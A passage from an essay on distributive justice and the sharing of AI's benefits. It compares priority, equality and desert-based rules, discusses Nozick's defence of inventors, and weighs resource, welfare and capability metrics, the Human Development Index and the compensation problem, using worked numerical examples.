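Under priority to the worst off, the donor gives each unit to whichever group is lowest at the time. The first 30 units bring the poorest group up to 40. The donor then splits the other 90 equally between the two lower groups, which both end at 85.

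Equal shares leave the gap between the top and bottom groups unchanged at 90. This matters if the gap itself does harm. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane argue in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* that a powerful innovation available only to some people creates opportunities for domination and exclusion. Someone with this worry would prefer equal levels to equal shares. To bring every group to exactly 90, the donor would have to take 10 from the richest. The closest it can get by giving alone is 85, 85 and 100, the same result as priority to the worst off.

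Equality and priority can support different distributions when rewards affect how much there is to share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual objection to strict equality is that everyone can be better off if incomes are unequal. Suppose the richest group would increase the supply from 120 units to 170 if it could keep 20 of them. The richest group would then rise from level 100 to 120, and the other two groups could share the remaining 150 units and reach level 100 each. Rawls's rule favours this arrangement because it lifts the worst off from 85 to 100. A person who cared only about equality would have reason to object, because the gap between top and bottom grows from 15 to 20.

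Absolute priority for the worst off can also look extreme. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* compares two possible worlds of seven billion people. In one, everybody has $366 a year, a dollar above subsistence. In the other, one person has $365 and everybody else has $80,000. The first world is better under a rule that counts only the lowest income. A milder rule, which gives extra but limited weight to gains for the worst off, could rank the second higher. Both rules give the same result in the 120-unit example, because a unit does as much good for the poorest group as for anyone else.

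The guaranteed minimum uses only 70 units and does not determine who should get the other 50. Anyone who adopts it needs a second rule for the remainder, or a higher minimum. Greatest total benefit gives even less guidance here, because every way of handing out all 120 units adds 120 to the total.

Dividing by contribution gives the richest group nine times as much as the poorest. The ratio is an assumption, but a similar one could hold for AI, since the leading laboratories and much of the tax money behind them are in rich countries. People who call for wide sharing often appeal to humanity's shared knowledge. If they also want shares to match contributions, the result may favour those who already have the most.

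### The case for the inventor

The philosopher Robert Nozick would reject all five rules. In his view, a distribution is just if people acquired what they have legitimately, whatever pattern results. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) retells his best-known example, in which a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else. If the earlier distribution was just and every fan paid willingly, it is hard to say who has suffered an injustice. To restore the earlier pattern, a government would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back.

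Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, applies this view to invention. He accepts one limit on property, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may take something unowned if this leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore may not charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because the sick can still get the same chemicals and so are no worse off than if he had never made the drug.

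An AI developer could similarly argue that nobody had its model before it trained one. But advanced chips are scarcer than the researcher's materials, and a company that bought nearly all the chips would look more like the owner of the water hole. Even then, Nozick would object only if others ended up below a very low baseline, which he thinks a free market would hardly ever cause. He would also not compensate a clerk who loses her job to the model, because he does not count losses from competition.

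Cohen argues in *Nozick on Appropriation* that Nozick's theory rests on self-ownership, the idea that each person owns herself and her powers, rather than on freedom. This is why the theory appeals to inventors, who can say that an idea came from their own minds and that taxing away the proceeds is like taking their labour.

The Universal Declaration also gives inventors some support, because the second paragraph of Article 27 protects the "moral and material interests" of anyone who produces a scientific, literary or artistic work. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes the same protection alongside the right to enjoy the benefits of science. Anyone who cites Article 27 in favour of sharing therefore has to take account of the author's rights too.

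There is also a practical argument for inventors' claims, which does not depend on what they deserve. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on each of five projects and only one succeeds. That project must earn $5 billion for the developer to break even. An outsider who sees only the successful project would think it had earned five times its cost, and a government might decide that most of the money should go to the public. Investors would then have little reason to fund the next five projects, and there would be less to share. Nozick adds that under private property an inventor does not have to persuade one particular person or small group to try a new idea, and that people can choose which risks to bear. A public fund that controlled all research would remove both advantages.

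### How far the replies go

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. They think inventors may have a claim to more than other people because of their effort, skill and costs, and they reject only a claim to exclusive benefit. Against Nozick, they argue that owning oneself is different from owning an invention. A patent on a drug forbids everyone else to make it, and it is hard to see how one person's work could impose that duty on people who never agreed to it. This is even harder to justify if many people contributed to the work or already had claims of their own.

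This reply works better against patents than against secrets. The Chamberlens hid their forceps but did not forbid anyone else to make them, and a developer that keeps its model weights on its own servers is doing much the same. Showing that either should share requires a positive duty to help, such as one based on human rights or beneficence, and Nozick denies that anyone may enforce such duties.

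Even Nozick's theory limits what inventors can keep. Nozick argues that a patent should not bind people who make the same invention independently, so the Chamberlens could not have stopped Palfijn from using his forceps. He also suggests that patents should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the discovery. Leading AI developers often produce similar systems within months of one another. If their inventions also come only months apart, Nozick's reasoning would support only very short patents.

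Article 27 gives inventors only limited protection. According to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 17* (2006), the author's right belongs to human creators, alone or in groups, and not to companies. It includes recognition as the creator and enough material protection to secure an adequate standard of living, which a single payment or a temporary exclusive right can provide. The engineers who build a frontier system are therefore entitled to credit and decent pay, but their employer has no human right to the system's profits. The employer may still hold patents and copyrights, which governments grant for policy reasons and can change.

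The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also wants governments to balance authors' interests against other people's rights, in particular by preventing unreasonably high prices for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that people needed for health care or education, although AI is not on the Committee's list.

The argument about investment is the most persuasive of the three, and any workable scheme has to take it into account. It justifies a reward large enough to attract investment, allowing for projects that fail, but no larger. Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept about 2% of the value they created suggests that innovators do not need to keep nearly all of that value to have a reason to invent.

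Rewards also need not come from high prices. *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science* (Yu, 2025) treats the committee's *General comment No. 25* (2020) as the authoritative reading of the right to science. In that comment, the committee accepts that patents encourage private research, but notes that they draw money towards profitable problems and away from diseases that mostly affect the poor, and that they can put new medicines out of reach. One remedy is a market entry reward, which pays a company for a successful product regardless of how much of it the company sells. For instance, a government could offer $5 billion for a malaria vaccine on condition that the company sells it at cost. The winner would then recover its spending on failed projects from the reward rather than from poor patients.

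### Broome on weaker claims

Even if the inventor has the strongest claim, it does not follow that she should get everything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones, but that "weaker claims require some satisfaction". Under his theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) give the example of Romeo, who owes Abram $20 and Benvolio $60 but has only $40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so each man should get half of what he is owed, $10 for Abram and $30 for Benvolio. In their other example, Anna worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta worked three. If the project is worth $20, Anna should get $5 and Beta $15.

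Abram had a claim to the full $20 whatever happened to anyone else, so he has lost something even after Romeo divides the money fairly. Anna was only ever entitled to a share, so she has lost nothing. Wintein and Heilmann call Abram's claim absolute and Anna's notional. A human-rights claim seems closer to Abram's, because a hungry person needs a certain amount of food however many others are hungry. Claims based on contribution are closer to Anna's.

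Broome's principle is limited as a reply to inventors. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome treats fairness as purely comparative, so people with equal claims are treated fairly even if none of them gets anything. If the Chamberlens had thrown their forceps into the Thames, no patient could have complained of unfairness in this sense, because none would have been treated better than another. Broome also holds that claims should be satisfied, but he treats this as a separate moral requirement. Wintein and Heilmann would make it part of fairness itself and give absolute claims priority when they conflict with comparative ones.

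Broome also does not fully explain who has a claim. In Piller's example, a person may need an onion for dinner without having a claim to one from every household in town. Nozick could accept everything Broome says about dividing a good among claimants and still insist that the inventor is the only claimant. Broome's principle rules out exclusive benefit only if one of the five arguments shows that other people have claims too. The arguments from need and contribution seem strong enough to show this, at least for technologies that meet basic needs or that many people helped to create.

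In the 120-unit example, a donor could combine these two criteria by first spending 70 units to bring everyone up to 60, then dividing the remaining 50 by contribution. The groups would get about 54, 28 and 38 units. The richest group would get the 38, compared with 90 under contribution alone and nothing under priority to the worst off. This division gives something to every group with a claim, but Broome's principle does not require these exact amounts, because it does not specify how strong each claim is.

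### When there is not enough

The five arguments are easiest to reconcile for goods like software, which everyone can have at once, but they conflict when a donor has to choose among recipients. If the donor had only 35 units instead of 120, it could not bring both poorer groups up to 60, and even people who accepted the human-rights argument would disagree about what to do.

- Giving each group half of what it lacks, as Romeo does with his debts, means 25 units for the poorest and 10 for the middle group. They end at 35 and 50.
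- Helping the worst off first means 32.5 and 2.5 units, which brings both groups to 42.5.
- Getting as many people as possible over the line means giving the middle group the 20 units it needs and the poorest group the other 15. They end at 60 and 25.

The last of these is the only one that brings anybody up to the minimum, which makes it tempting for a donor who has to report results. But it also leaves the people in greatest need furthest behind, which is hard to reconcile with a concern for basic needs.

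The other arguments lead to further disagreements. Suppose a health ministry in a poor country and a leading university in a rich one both apply for a month's use of a large cluster of chips. The ministry would use it to improve tuberculosis diagnosis in its own clinics, and the university to develop a crop model that would help farmers in many countries. The ministry has the stronger claim on grounds of need, luck and unjust institutions. The university has the stronger claim on grounds of beneficence if its model would reach those farmers, and probably on grounds of contribution too, because of its past research.

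The arguments from luck and from institutions can also conflict. Two countries may be equally poor, one because it has bad soil and no coast, the other because a dictator sold its oil abroad and kept the money. By the argument from luck, their citizens have equally strong claims, since nobody chose to be born in either country. The argument from institutions gives citizens of the second country a stronger claim, because the rules of world trade allowed the dictator to sell what belonged to them.

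Some goods cannot be split. If two hospitals have equal claims to the last place in an early-access programme, Broome would hold a lottery. Piller explains that a lottery is only second best in fairness, because one hospital still gets the place and the other does not. Giving the place to neither would treat them equally but waste it. Competitors may still prefer that outcome. For example, two rival states might each rather see a prestigious project go to no one than risk losing it to the other.

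When claims are unequal, Broome would give the stronger claimant better odds rather than certain success. If one hospital's claim were three times as strong as another's, it would get three lottery tickets and the other would get one. Critics reply that hardly anyone could calculate the right odds, and a developer would struggle to say whether a claim was twice or three times as strong as another. But the developer could still draw lots among applicants whose claims it cannot rank, which would be fairer than choosing the ones it already knows.

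## Should recipients be compared by their resources, their welfare or their capabilities?

The 120-unit example put three groups at levels 10, 40 and 100 without specifying what the levels measured. The group at 10 might have the least money, enjoy life the least or be able to do the least, and different people may be worst off by each measure. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) criticised the measures philosophers then favoured and proposed a new one. The debate since has produced many metrics, most of them versions of resources, welfare or capability.

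### What each metric compares

Rawls compares people by the all-purpose means he calls primary goods, which include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Basic liberties take priority over his rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off. He leaves out natural goods such as health and intelligence.

Ronald Dworkin, who also wanted to equalise resources, counted a person's physical and mental powers among them. Nobody can redistribute eyesight, so he proposed paying money to people who lack it and used an imaginary insurance market to set the amount. Suppose everyone has the same income and knows that one person in a hundred will go blind, but not who. If people would typically pay $200 a year for a policy that pays $20,000 a year to anyone who goes blind, then under Dworkin's proposal the government should tax everyone $200 and pay each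 blind person $20,000. Few people would buy cover against being unable to sing, so people who cannot sing would not be compensated.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, distinguishes welfare as enjoyment from welfare as the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Under equality of welfare, everyone should have the same amount of one or the other. Richard Arneson's revision, equal opportunity for welfare, requires only that people have equal chances of a good life, so someone who gambles her chances away has no claim to more. Cohen prefers "equal access to advantage", where advantage includes both resources and welfare, and people have a claim when they lack either one through no choice of their own.

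Sen compares people by their capabilities. His examples of basic ones are moving about, getting enough to eat, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. Robeyns (2011) reports in *The Capability Approach* that Sen refuses to draw up a definitive list and leaves the choice to public debate. Martha Nussbaum's list has ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; and control over one's environment. In her theory, every government should bring its citizens up to a threshold under each heading, though Nussbaum (2014) accepts that no nation fully does this.

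### People who need more to do the same

Suppose two people each have $15,000 a year, and one of them cannot walk. If a wheelchair and accessible transport cost her $5,000 a year, she has $10,000 left for everything else. By Rawls's metric, the two are equally well off. Rawls wanted to first work out a theory for people with needs in the normal range, then extend it to severe disability. Sen replies that the problem goes far beyond severe disability, because needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size. He calls measuring goods while ignoring what they do for people a kind of fetishism.

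Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, defends comparing people by their resources and shows that this standard can handle more of these cases than Sen allows. Pogge would give the pregnant woman in Bojer's example the same larger ration of rice, because it has to feed two people. He also accepts that a job paying $910 a month in Alaska is worse than the same job at $900 in San Diego, because the worker in Alaska has to spend more than the extra $10 on heating and warm clothes. A planner can subtract those costs without asking about anyone's capabilities.

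Pogge adds that a society owes compensation for disabilities it helped to cause. Everyone benefits from roads, so everyone should pay towards the care of a child injured by a car. If society played no part in a disability, Pogge thinks justice may require nothing extra, although humanity or solidarity may. This is a large concession, since a child born unable to walk needs a wheelchair as much as the child hit by the car.

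Dworkin's insurance would pay for both wheelchairs, but Cohen describes a case it would miss. A man can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. His arms work, so he lacks no resource in Dworkin's sense, yet egalitarians would surely want to buy him the medicine. Cohen thinks that counting the ability to move without pain as a resource the man lacks only restates a claim about his welfare.

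If people are compared by their welfare, who should get more depends heavily on the rule for distribution. Sen considers a disabled person who gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. Suppose, for example, that her welfare is the square root of her income, his is twice the square root of his, and they have $30,000 to divide. Equal welfare requires giving her $24,000 and him $6,000. Maximizing total welfare requires the reverse, because at an equal division an extra dollar adds more to his welfare than to hers. She is then worse off both because she gets less welfare from the same income and because she has less income. Sen does not claim that disabled people in general gain less from money, only that a utilitarian would have to treat them this way if they did.

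### Expensive tastes

Dworkin's character Louis needs old claret and plovers' eggs to be as happy as other people are with ordinary food. Under equality of welfare, the others would have to pay for his dinners. Rawls objects that people help form their own tastes and should take responsibility for them. He therefore compares people by their primary goods, and Louis gets the same income as anyone else.

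Cohen agrees that the case of Louis defeats equality of welfare, but he does not think we should measure resources instead. Louis taught himself to like claret, so his case can be handled by making people pay for the tastes they choose. Other people did not choose their expensive tastes. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford, and cannot help hating fishing. By Dworkin's test they have equal resources, because Paul could afford to fish too, but Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. He makes the same point about poor people in Britain who need more fuel to be comfortable because they feel the cold more than others. Their taste for warmth is expensive, but it would be harsh to tell them to acquire a different one.

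Jude, another of Dworkin's characters, is a difficult case for equal opportunity for welfare. He had very modest wants until he read Hemingway and developed a desire to watch bullfights. He now needs more money than before to reach an average level of welfare, though still less than most people. Arneson's view would leave him poor because he chose the new taste, while Dworkin's would give him a full equal share. Cohen thinks Jude should have enough to travel to Spain but might fairly accept a little less than others, because he gets more welfare than most people from the same amount of money. Cohen's answer seems the most sensible of the three, but he admits that it combines two very different kinds of advantage and that he has no systematic way to weigh them.

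Judging responsibility is also hard in practice. Cohen says that nobody can tell whether many grumpy people are at fault for being grumpy. He finds Rawls inconsistent here as well. Rawls declines to reward effort because it cannot be separated from the luck of being talented, but he makes people bear the full cost of tastes for which they are only partly responsible.

Comparing people by their resources does not by itself make them bear the consequences of their choices. Vallentyne (2003) points out in *Distribution of What?* that if resources must be equal at every moment, people who saved will have to keep paying people who spent. To hold people responsible for their choices, a scheme has to equalise starting points or the effects of luck, whether it measures resources, welfare or capabilities.

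Capability theories that cover only basic abilities give Louis no claim, because he can already eat well. Among states, his equivalent might be a ministry that insists on the newest frontier system when an older open-weight model would do. But Vallentyne's *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being* argues that a theory of justice should not leave out any capability. Singing beautifully, for example, isn't necessary for a good life but can greatly improve one. If every ability counts, so does dining on plovers' eggs, and the theory needs a test of choice like Cohen's to exclude it. Vallentyne concludes that the best version of the capability view is almost the same as equal opportunity for well-being. That seems right for a theory that counts every capability, but a donor who covers only reading, health and mobility is still doing something different from promoting well-being in general.

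### People who have learned to be content

Sen changes his example so that the disabled person is as happy as anyone else. She may have a sunny temperament, expect little from life, or believe that God will reward her later. If claims depend on welfare, she has no claim to a wheelchair, even under a rule of equality. Robeyns describes the wider problem, usually called adaptation, in which people adjust their wants to poverty or oppressive social norms. A woman who grew up being told that girls do not need to read may report that she is satisfied with her life. A donor who gave priority to the least satisfied could then place her behind a student annoyed at losing access to the latest chatbot.

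Equal opportunity for welfare does not solve this. Cohen uses the example of Dickens's Tiny Tim, a disabled boy whose cheerful nature gives him plenty of opportunity for happiness, but who should still get help to walk. Counting satisfied preferences also fails if the woman has learned not to want what she cannot have.

The resource and capability metrics would both identify her as badly off, since she has little money and cannot read. Pogge points out that adaptation is therefore an argument against welfare, but not for capability over resources. Anyone who overrules a person's own view of her life must also justify doing so. Capability theorists answer that they want to give her an option, which she may decline. Sen contrasts a rich person who fasts with a poor person who starves. Both are underfed, but only the first could eat. Sen still gives happiness some weight, and he criticises Rawls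 for making it irrelevant.

### Does compensation rank people by their endowments?

Pogge's main objection to the capability metric is that, since everybody has some weakness, a person who claims extra resources for a natural disadvantage has to show that she is worse endowed overall. People differ in countless ways, and few would swap their body, mind and talents as a whole for someone else's. There is no agreed way to weigh a perfect memory against perfect teeth, so a society can see its members as different without ranking them. Pogge imagines an official letter to claimants that begins "Dear Naturally Disfavored". Many disability groups reject such labels, partly because officials can use them elsewhere, for instance to give less weight to a disabled person's years of life when medical care is scarce.

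He would prefer the claimant to say that society has arranged things to suit other people. If traffic signals are visible but silent, the city treats blind people worse than sighted people and could make up for it with free guide dogs. If the signals also make a sound, the city may not owe blind people guide dogs, even though they still get around less easily than sighted people.

Pogge's other objection is practical. Everyone would have to agree on a list of capabilities, how to measure and weight each one, and the value of different natural endowments. Someone would also have to pay for the compensation, and Pogge complains that capability theorists have written thousands of pages without explaining who. He asks, for example, whether people with a slow metabolism should get less food than average if people with a fast one get extra.

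Anderson (2010), in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, replies that capability can serve as a public standard because it is objective. Her examples include literacy, health and mobility, which others can check more easily than happiness. She also argues that a capability standard addresses discrimination against disabled people better than a resource standard does, and gives better guidance for health and education services. Schools support her case, because a government that spends the same amount on every pupil but never checks whether they can read knows very little about how fairly it is treating them.

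In earlier work, Anderson counted only the capabilities that people need to escape oppression and take part as equal citizens. She would supply wheelchairs, for example, and, if nothing else worked, plastic surgery for people whom others shun for their looks. Her narrower list requires less measuring, but Pogge thinks it leaves the stigma in place because recipients would still be told that they fall short.

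The objection is stronger against a scheme that gives each person a single score for her whole life than against one that deals with a particular ability. A library can lend large-print books to a reader with poor eyesight without judging her worse endowed than her neighbours. Most schemes for sharing AI would be more like the library. Robeyns adds that Rawls's own metric may fail the publicity test, because it includes opportunities, which are also hard to verify. Arneson would accept a less public standard if justice required it.

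Kelleher takes a position between the two sides. He thinks they agree that being able to walk or read matters, but disagree about whether lacking such an ability creates a duty of justice, which a government may enforce. He explains the appeal of resources with a story about three children who make a flute together. It seems fair for each to have it for an equal time, even if one plays better and another has no other toys. People who produce something together are entitled to a share of the product, which is a good rather than a capability.

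Kelleher accepts this reasoning but denies that contribution is the only thing relevant to justice. He proposes that people owe one another sufficient concern for serious shortfalls in capability, but need not eliminate every one. He calls this supply-side sufficientarianism because it sets a standard for the effort of those who help, whereas Nussbaum's threshold sets a standard for the condition of those who receive help. Under Nussbaum's theory, a country where some adults cannot read is failing them, but under Kelleher's it may have done its duty if it has put a reasonable amount of money and effort into teaching them.

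The word "reasonable" is vague, but Kelleher points out that laws against drunk driving are also a matter of justice, although no sharp line separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. He also draws support from Pogge's own suggestion, in work on human rights, that people may have a very strong right not to be deprived of something and a weaker right to aid when they lack it. Kelleher's approach suits international sharing because no donor can remove every disadvantage. However, a donor can easily declare its own efforts sufficient, so agreeing on a minimum contribution beforehand would help.

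### The superefficient recipient

In the $30,000 example, the person who got twice as much welfare from money received 80% of it under the rule of greatest total welfare. Sen calls such a person a pleasure-wizard. Nozick took the idea further in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* with the utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximising total welfare would require everyone to sacrifice everything to it. If the pleasure-wizard in the example got a hundred times as much welfare from a given income as the disabled person, instead of twice as much, the disabled person would be left with $3.

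Human beings probably do not differ this much, but Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that minds running on computers might. If such minds could have welfare, engineers might copy them cheaply in huge numbers, design them to feel more intense pleasure, or run them much faster than a human brain, so that each lived through many years of experience in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that gain this much from resources super-beneficiaries. Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare, but a donor that adopts total welfare as its standard would have to favour such minds if they ever exist.

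Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people and digital minds could compromise. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and people 0.01%, total welfare would be close to its maximum. People could still do very well if AI had made the world rich enough. If world output grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's output. The compromise depends on this enormous growth, and on the digital minds or their owners honoring the agreement.

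The trouble comes from the distribution rule at least as much as from the metric. Under equal welfare, the superefficient recipient would get the $3 and the disabled person nearly all the rest. Sen notes that a planner could also judge claims by how much each unit adds to total capability. A donor who did this with AI would favour skilled engineers with fast internet connections, since they can do the most with it.

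Equal shares of money would not protect people's portion either if digital minds were cheap to copy. If a fund divided its money equally among 1,000 people and 999,000 copies of a digital mind, the people would together get 0.1% of it. The only ways to avoid this would be to limit who may make copies or to decide that a copy does not have a full claim of its own.

### One subscription, two traders

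Suppose a donor gives the same $20-a-month AI subscription to two market traders in northern Ghana. Kofi reads English, which the model handles well. Amina reads only Dagbani, and the model's answers in Dagbani are often wrong.

If the donor compares resources by their price, the two traders have received the same and Amina has no further claim. Dworkin might ask whether people would insure against this disadvantage if they did not know what their first language would be. Pogge could compare the model to a silent traffic signal, since both are built for some users and not others. He could also point out that Amina would read English if her government had given her the schooling it gave Kofi. A careful defender of resources can therefore justify helping her. But to see that the subscription is worth less to Amina, the donor has to look at what she can do with it, as capability theorists do.

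If the donor compares welfare, it needs to know how the traders feel. Amina may have expected little and be pleased with what she got, while Kofi is irritated by the usage limits. A satisfaction survey might then lead the donor to upgrade Kofi's plan. Under equal opportunity for welfare, the donor would also ask whether Amina could have avoided her disadvantage. She did not choose her first language, but she might be able to learn English now. Cohen would have others subsidise her learning, unless it costs more than compensating her another way.

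A donor who compares capabilities would ask whether each trader can check a wholesale price, write to the tax office or understand a medicine leaflet. Amina can do fewer of these things, so she has the stronger claim. The donor would also see that a second subscription would not help her, but a model that works properly in Dagbani would help her and everyone else who reads the language.

Capability seems the best metric for this sort of scheme, where the donor wants to know whether a particular good helps a particular person. It is less suitable for dividing the profits of a joint project, because the partners are owed their shares, whatever they can do with the money. Welfare is the least reliable of the three metrics, although donors should still ask people how they feel about what they receive.

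### The capability approach applied to AI

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) uses Nussbaum's list to judge how the production and use of AI affect low- and middle-income countries. Mining minerals for computer hardware damages the environment where people live. Workers who help develop AI models often earn low wages, and some suffer trauma from the work. The same countries may miss out on the benefits because AI serves their languages poorly, and they have little say in the rules, which mostly come from the United States, the European Union and China.

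Sahebi and Formosa conclude that AI makes it harder for people around the world to reach the threshold for several of the capabilities on the list. They prefer capabilities to GDP or primary goods because people with the same resources lead different lives depending on their circumstances. They also draw on Nussbaum's ten principles for the world order. One is that rich countries should give a substantial part of their GDP to poorer ones. Another is that multinational companies are responsible for promoting capabilities where they operate, so an AI company that hires workers in a poor country would owe people there more than wages.

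Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge that some of these harms are not unique to AI. Nussbaum's list is also more useful for identifying harms than for adding up gains and losses. Suppose a worker earns enough from labelling violent images to rent a safe home, but the images give her nightmares. On Nussbaum's list, she has gained in bodily integrity but lost in emotions. Nussbaum treats each capability as a separate entitlement, so the home does not make up for the nightmares. That is a good reason to demand better working conditions, but it doesn't settle whether the country is better off with the industry.

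### Measuring whole countries

A donor choosing among countries cannot examine every resident's capabilities, so it needs statistics. Income alone can mislead. The New York Review of Books' *Amartya Sen* describes Sen's favourite example, the poor Indian state of Kerala, which educated its population well, especially its women. Between 1979 and 1991, Kerala's fertility rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 children per woman, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 under the one-child policy. Women in Kerala lived to 74 on average and men to 71, although men outlived women in most of South Asia at the time.

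The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) credits the approach with inspiring new social indicators. The best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the economist Mahbub ul Haq created with Sen's help and the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It scores each country's health, education and income by where they fall between fixed minimum and maximum values. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary country.

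| Measure | Lowest value | Highest value | Imaginary country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | 65 years | 0.69 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years | 12 years | 0.67 |
| Schooling adults have had | 0 years | 15 years | 6 years | 0.40 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $5,000 | 0.59 |

The life expectancy score is 0.69 because the country is 45 years above the lowest value on a scale that spans 65 years. The two schooling scores average 0.53. The income score uses logarithms, so an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one. The index multiplies the scores for health, education and income and takes the cube root, which gives 0.60. A very low score in one area therefore lowers the result more than it would in a simple average.

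The HDI measures capability only roughly, because life expectancy and schooling are achievements, and statisticians have to infer from them what people were able to do. The index is also an average, so it doesn't show whether girls get less schooling than boys or one region less than another. Since 2010, the UN agency has also published a version adjusted for inequality. Neither version includes internet access or language, so a donor of AI services would need other data to find people like Amina.

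Sen warned in 1979 that anyone who combined capabilities into one index would have to decide how much each was worth, and that the weights would depend partly on social convention. The HDI's formula sets such weights: in the imaginary country, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as about $450 more in annual income per person. In a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000, the equivalent is about $6,500. A donor who used the index to choose between funding clinics and raising incomes would put a much lower price on a year of life in the poorer country.

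## How can a transferable good make up for a lack that cannot be transferred away?

A donor can send a country money or computing credits and hope that they make up for things the country lacks and the donor cannot send, such as a longer life expectancy, a coastline or a generation of engineers. Economists call this the compensation problem, and *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006) surveys the attempts to solve it. In the simplest form of the problem, one good, such as money, can move between recipients, while other things that affect how well they do are fixed. These include health, genes and upbringing for people, and the landscape and the make-up of the population for countries.

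Compensating for a lack is easy if everyone agrees on a single quantity to equalise. Race organisers who want every horse to carry the same weight cannot move body weight from one rider to another, but they can add lead to the lighter riders' saddles. Compensation is harder when a society wants to correct some differences and leave others alone. Few people think the state should compensate anyone for being plain, and a national government may refuse to subsidise a region for its expensive habits or its pollution. A recipient's outcome depends on both kinds of difference, so a donor that sees only the outcome cannot tell how much of it to correct.

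### Compensating for luck and rewarding effort

Fleurbaey and Maniquet's first example uses a simple formula:

outcome = (*x* + *y*) × *z*

Here *x* is the amount of the transferable good a person receives, *y* is her social background, which she did not choose, and *z* is her effort. Background and effort can each be 1 or 3, and the four combinations are equally common. The donor can give out an average of 4 units of *x* per person. It wants to cancel the effect of background but accepts that people who try harder should do better. The table shows two policies that achieve this.

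| Background (*y*) | Effort (*z*) | Units under policy A | Outcome under A | Units under policy B | Outcome under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 27 |

Both policies satisfy what Fleurbaey and Maniquet call the principle of compensation, which requires that people who differ only in background end up equally well off. At each level of effort, the person with the worse background gets two more units, which exactly covers the gap.

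The policies differ in how they reward effort. Policy A follows the principle of natural reward: it gives the same amount to everyone with the same background, so it adds nothing to the reward that effort already brings. People who make three times the effort do three times as well. Under policy B they do nine times as well, because the donor also gives them six extra units. Policy B produces the greatest total outcome of any policy that cancels background, since a unit adds 3 to the outcome of someone who works hard and only 1 to that of someone who doesn't. The average outcome is 15 under policy B and 12 under policy A.

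Maximising the total does not always encourage effort, so policy B may not suit a donor who likes it for that reason. Fleurbaey and Maniquet also try a formula in which each extra unit helps less the better off a person already is. Hard workers then gain less from an extra unit than other people do, so maximising the total means giving hard workers fewer units. Among people with the worse background, hard workers get about 3.4 units and the others get 6.6. Whether the rule favours hard workers depends on the shape of a curve that no donor is likely to know precisely. Policy A seems the safer choice for a donor who only wants to correct for luck.

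### When full compensation is not neutral

Policy A follows both principles, but this is not always possible. In the second example, effort makes a person better at using the transferable good and does nothing for her background:

outcome = (*x* × *z*) + *y*

Someone with the worse background is still 2 points behind a person who makes the same effort from a better background. If her effort is 1, each extra unit of the good is worth 1 point to her, so she needs two units to catch up. If her effort is 3, each unit is worth 3 points and she needs only two thirds of a unit. Natural reward would require the extra amount to be the same in both cases, so the donor has to choose between following that principle and closing the gap at both levels of effort.

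| Background (*y*) | Effort (*z*) | Units with full compensation | Outcome | Units with neutral treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.33 | 14 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 14 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

With full compensation, a badly placed person who makes little effort gets more than one who works hard. Part of her payment makes up for her lack of effort, which the donor did not mean to cover. Neutral treatment avoids this but leaves her a point behind someone who tries no harder but started from a better background. It also puts the badly placed hard worker a point ahead of the well-placed one.

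Full compensation looks more attractive in the third example, where outcome = *x* + (*y* × *z*), because a better background now increases what the same effort achieves. Under a neutral policy that gives 6 units to everyone with the worse background and 2 to everyone else, hard workers reach 9 if they started badly and 11 if they started well. They tried equally hard, and their outcomes differ only because of backgrounds they did not choose. It would be odd to tell those who started badly that they are responsible for their effort when bad luck has reduced what that effort can achieve.

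Neither principle should therefore always take priority. Neutral treatment is easier to defend when compensation requires a large transfer because people make little effort. Full compensation is easier to defend when effort brings little reward because of bad luck. The conflict disappears if background and effort simply add up, as in outcome = *x* + *y* + *z*, because two extra units then close the gap at any level of effort. Real cases rarely work this way, since background often changes what effort achieves. A country's schools, for instance, affect how much its people can gain by working hard.

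### No-envy, conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence

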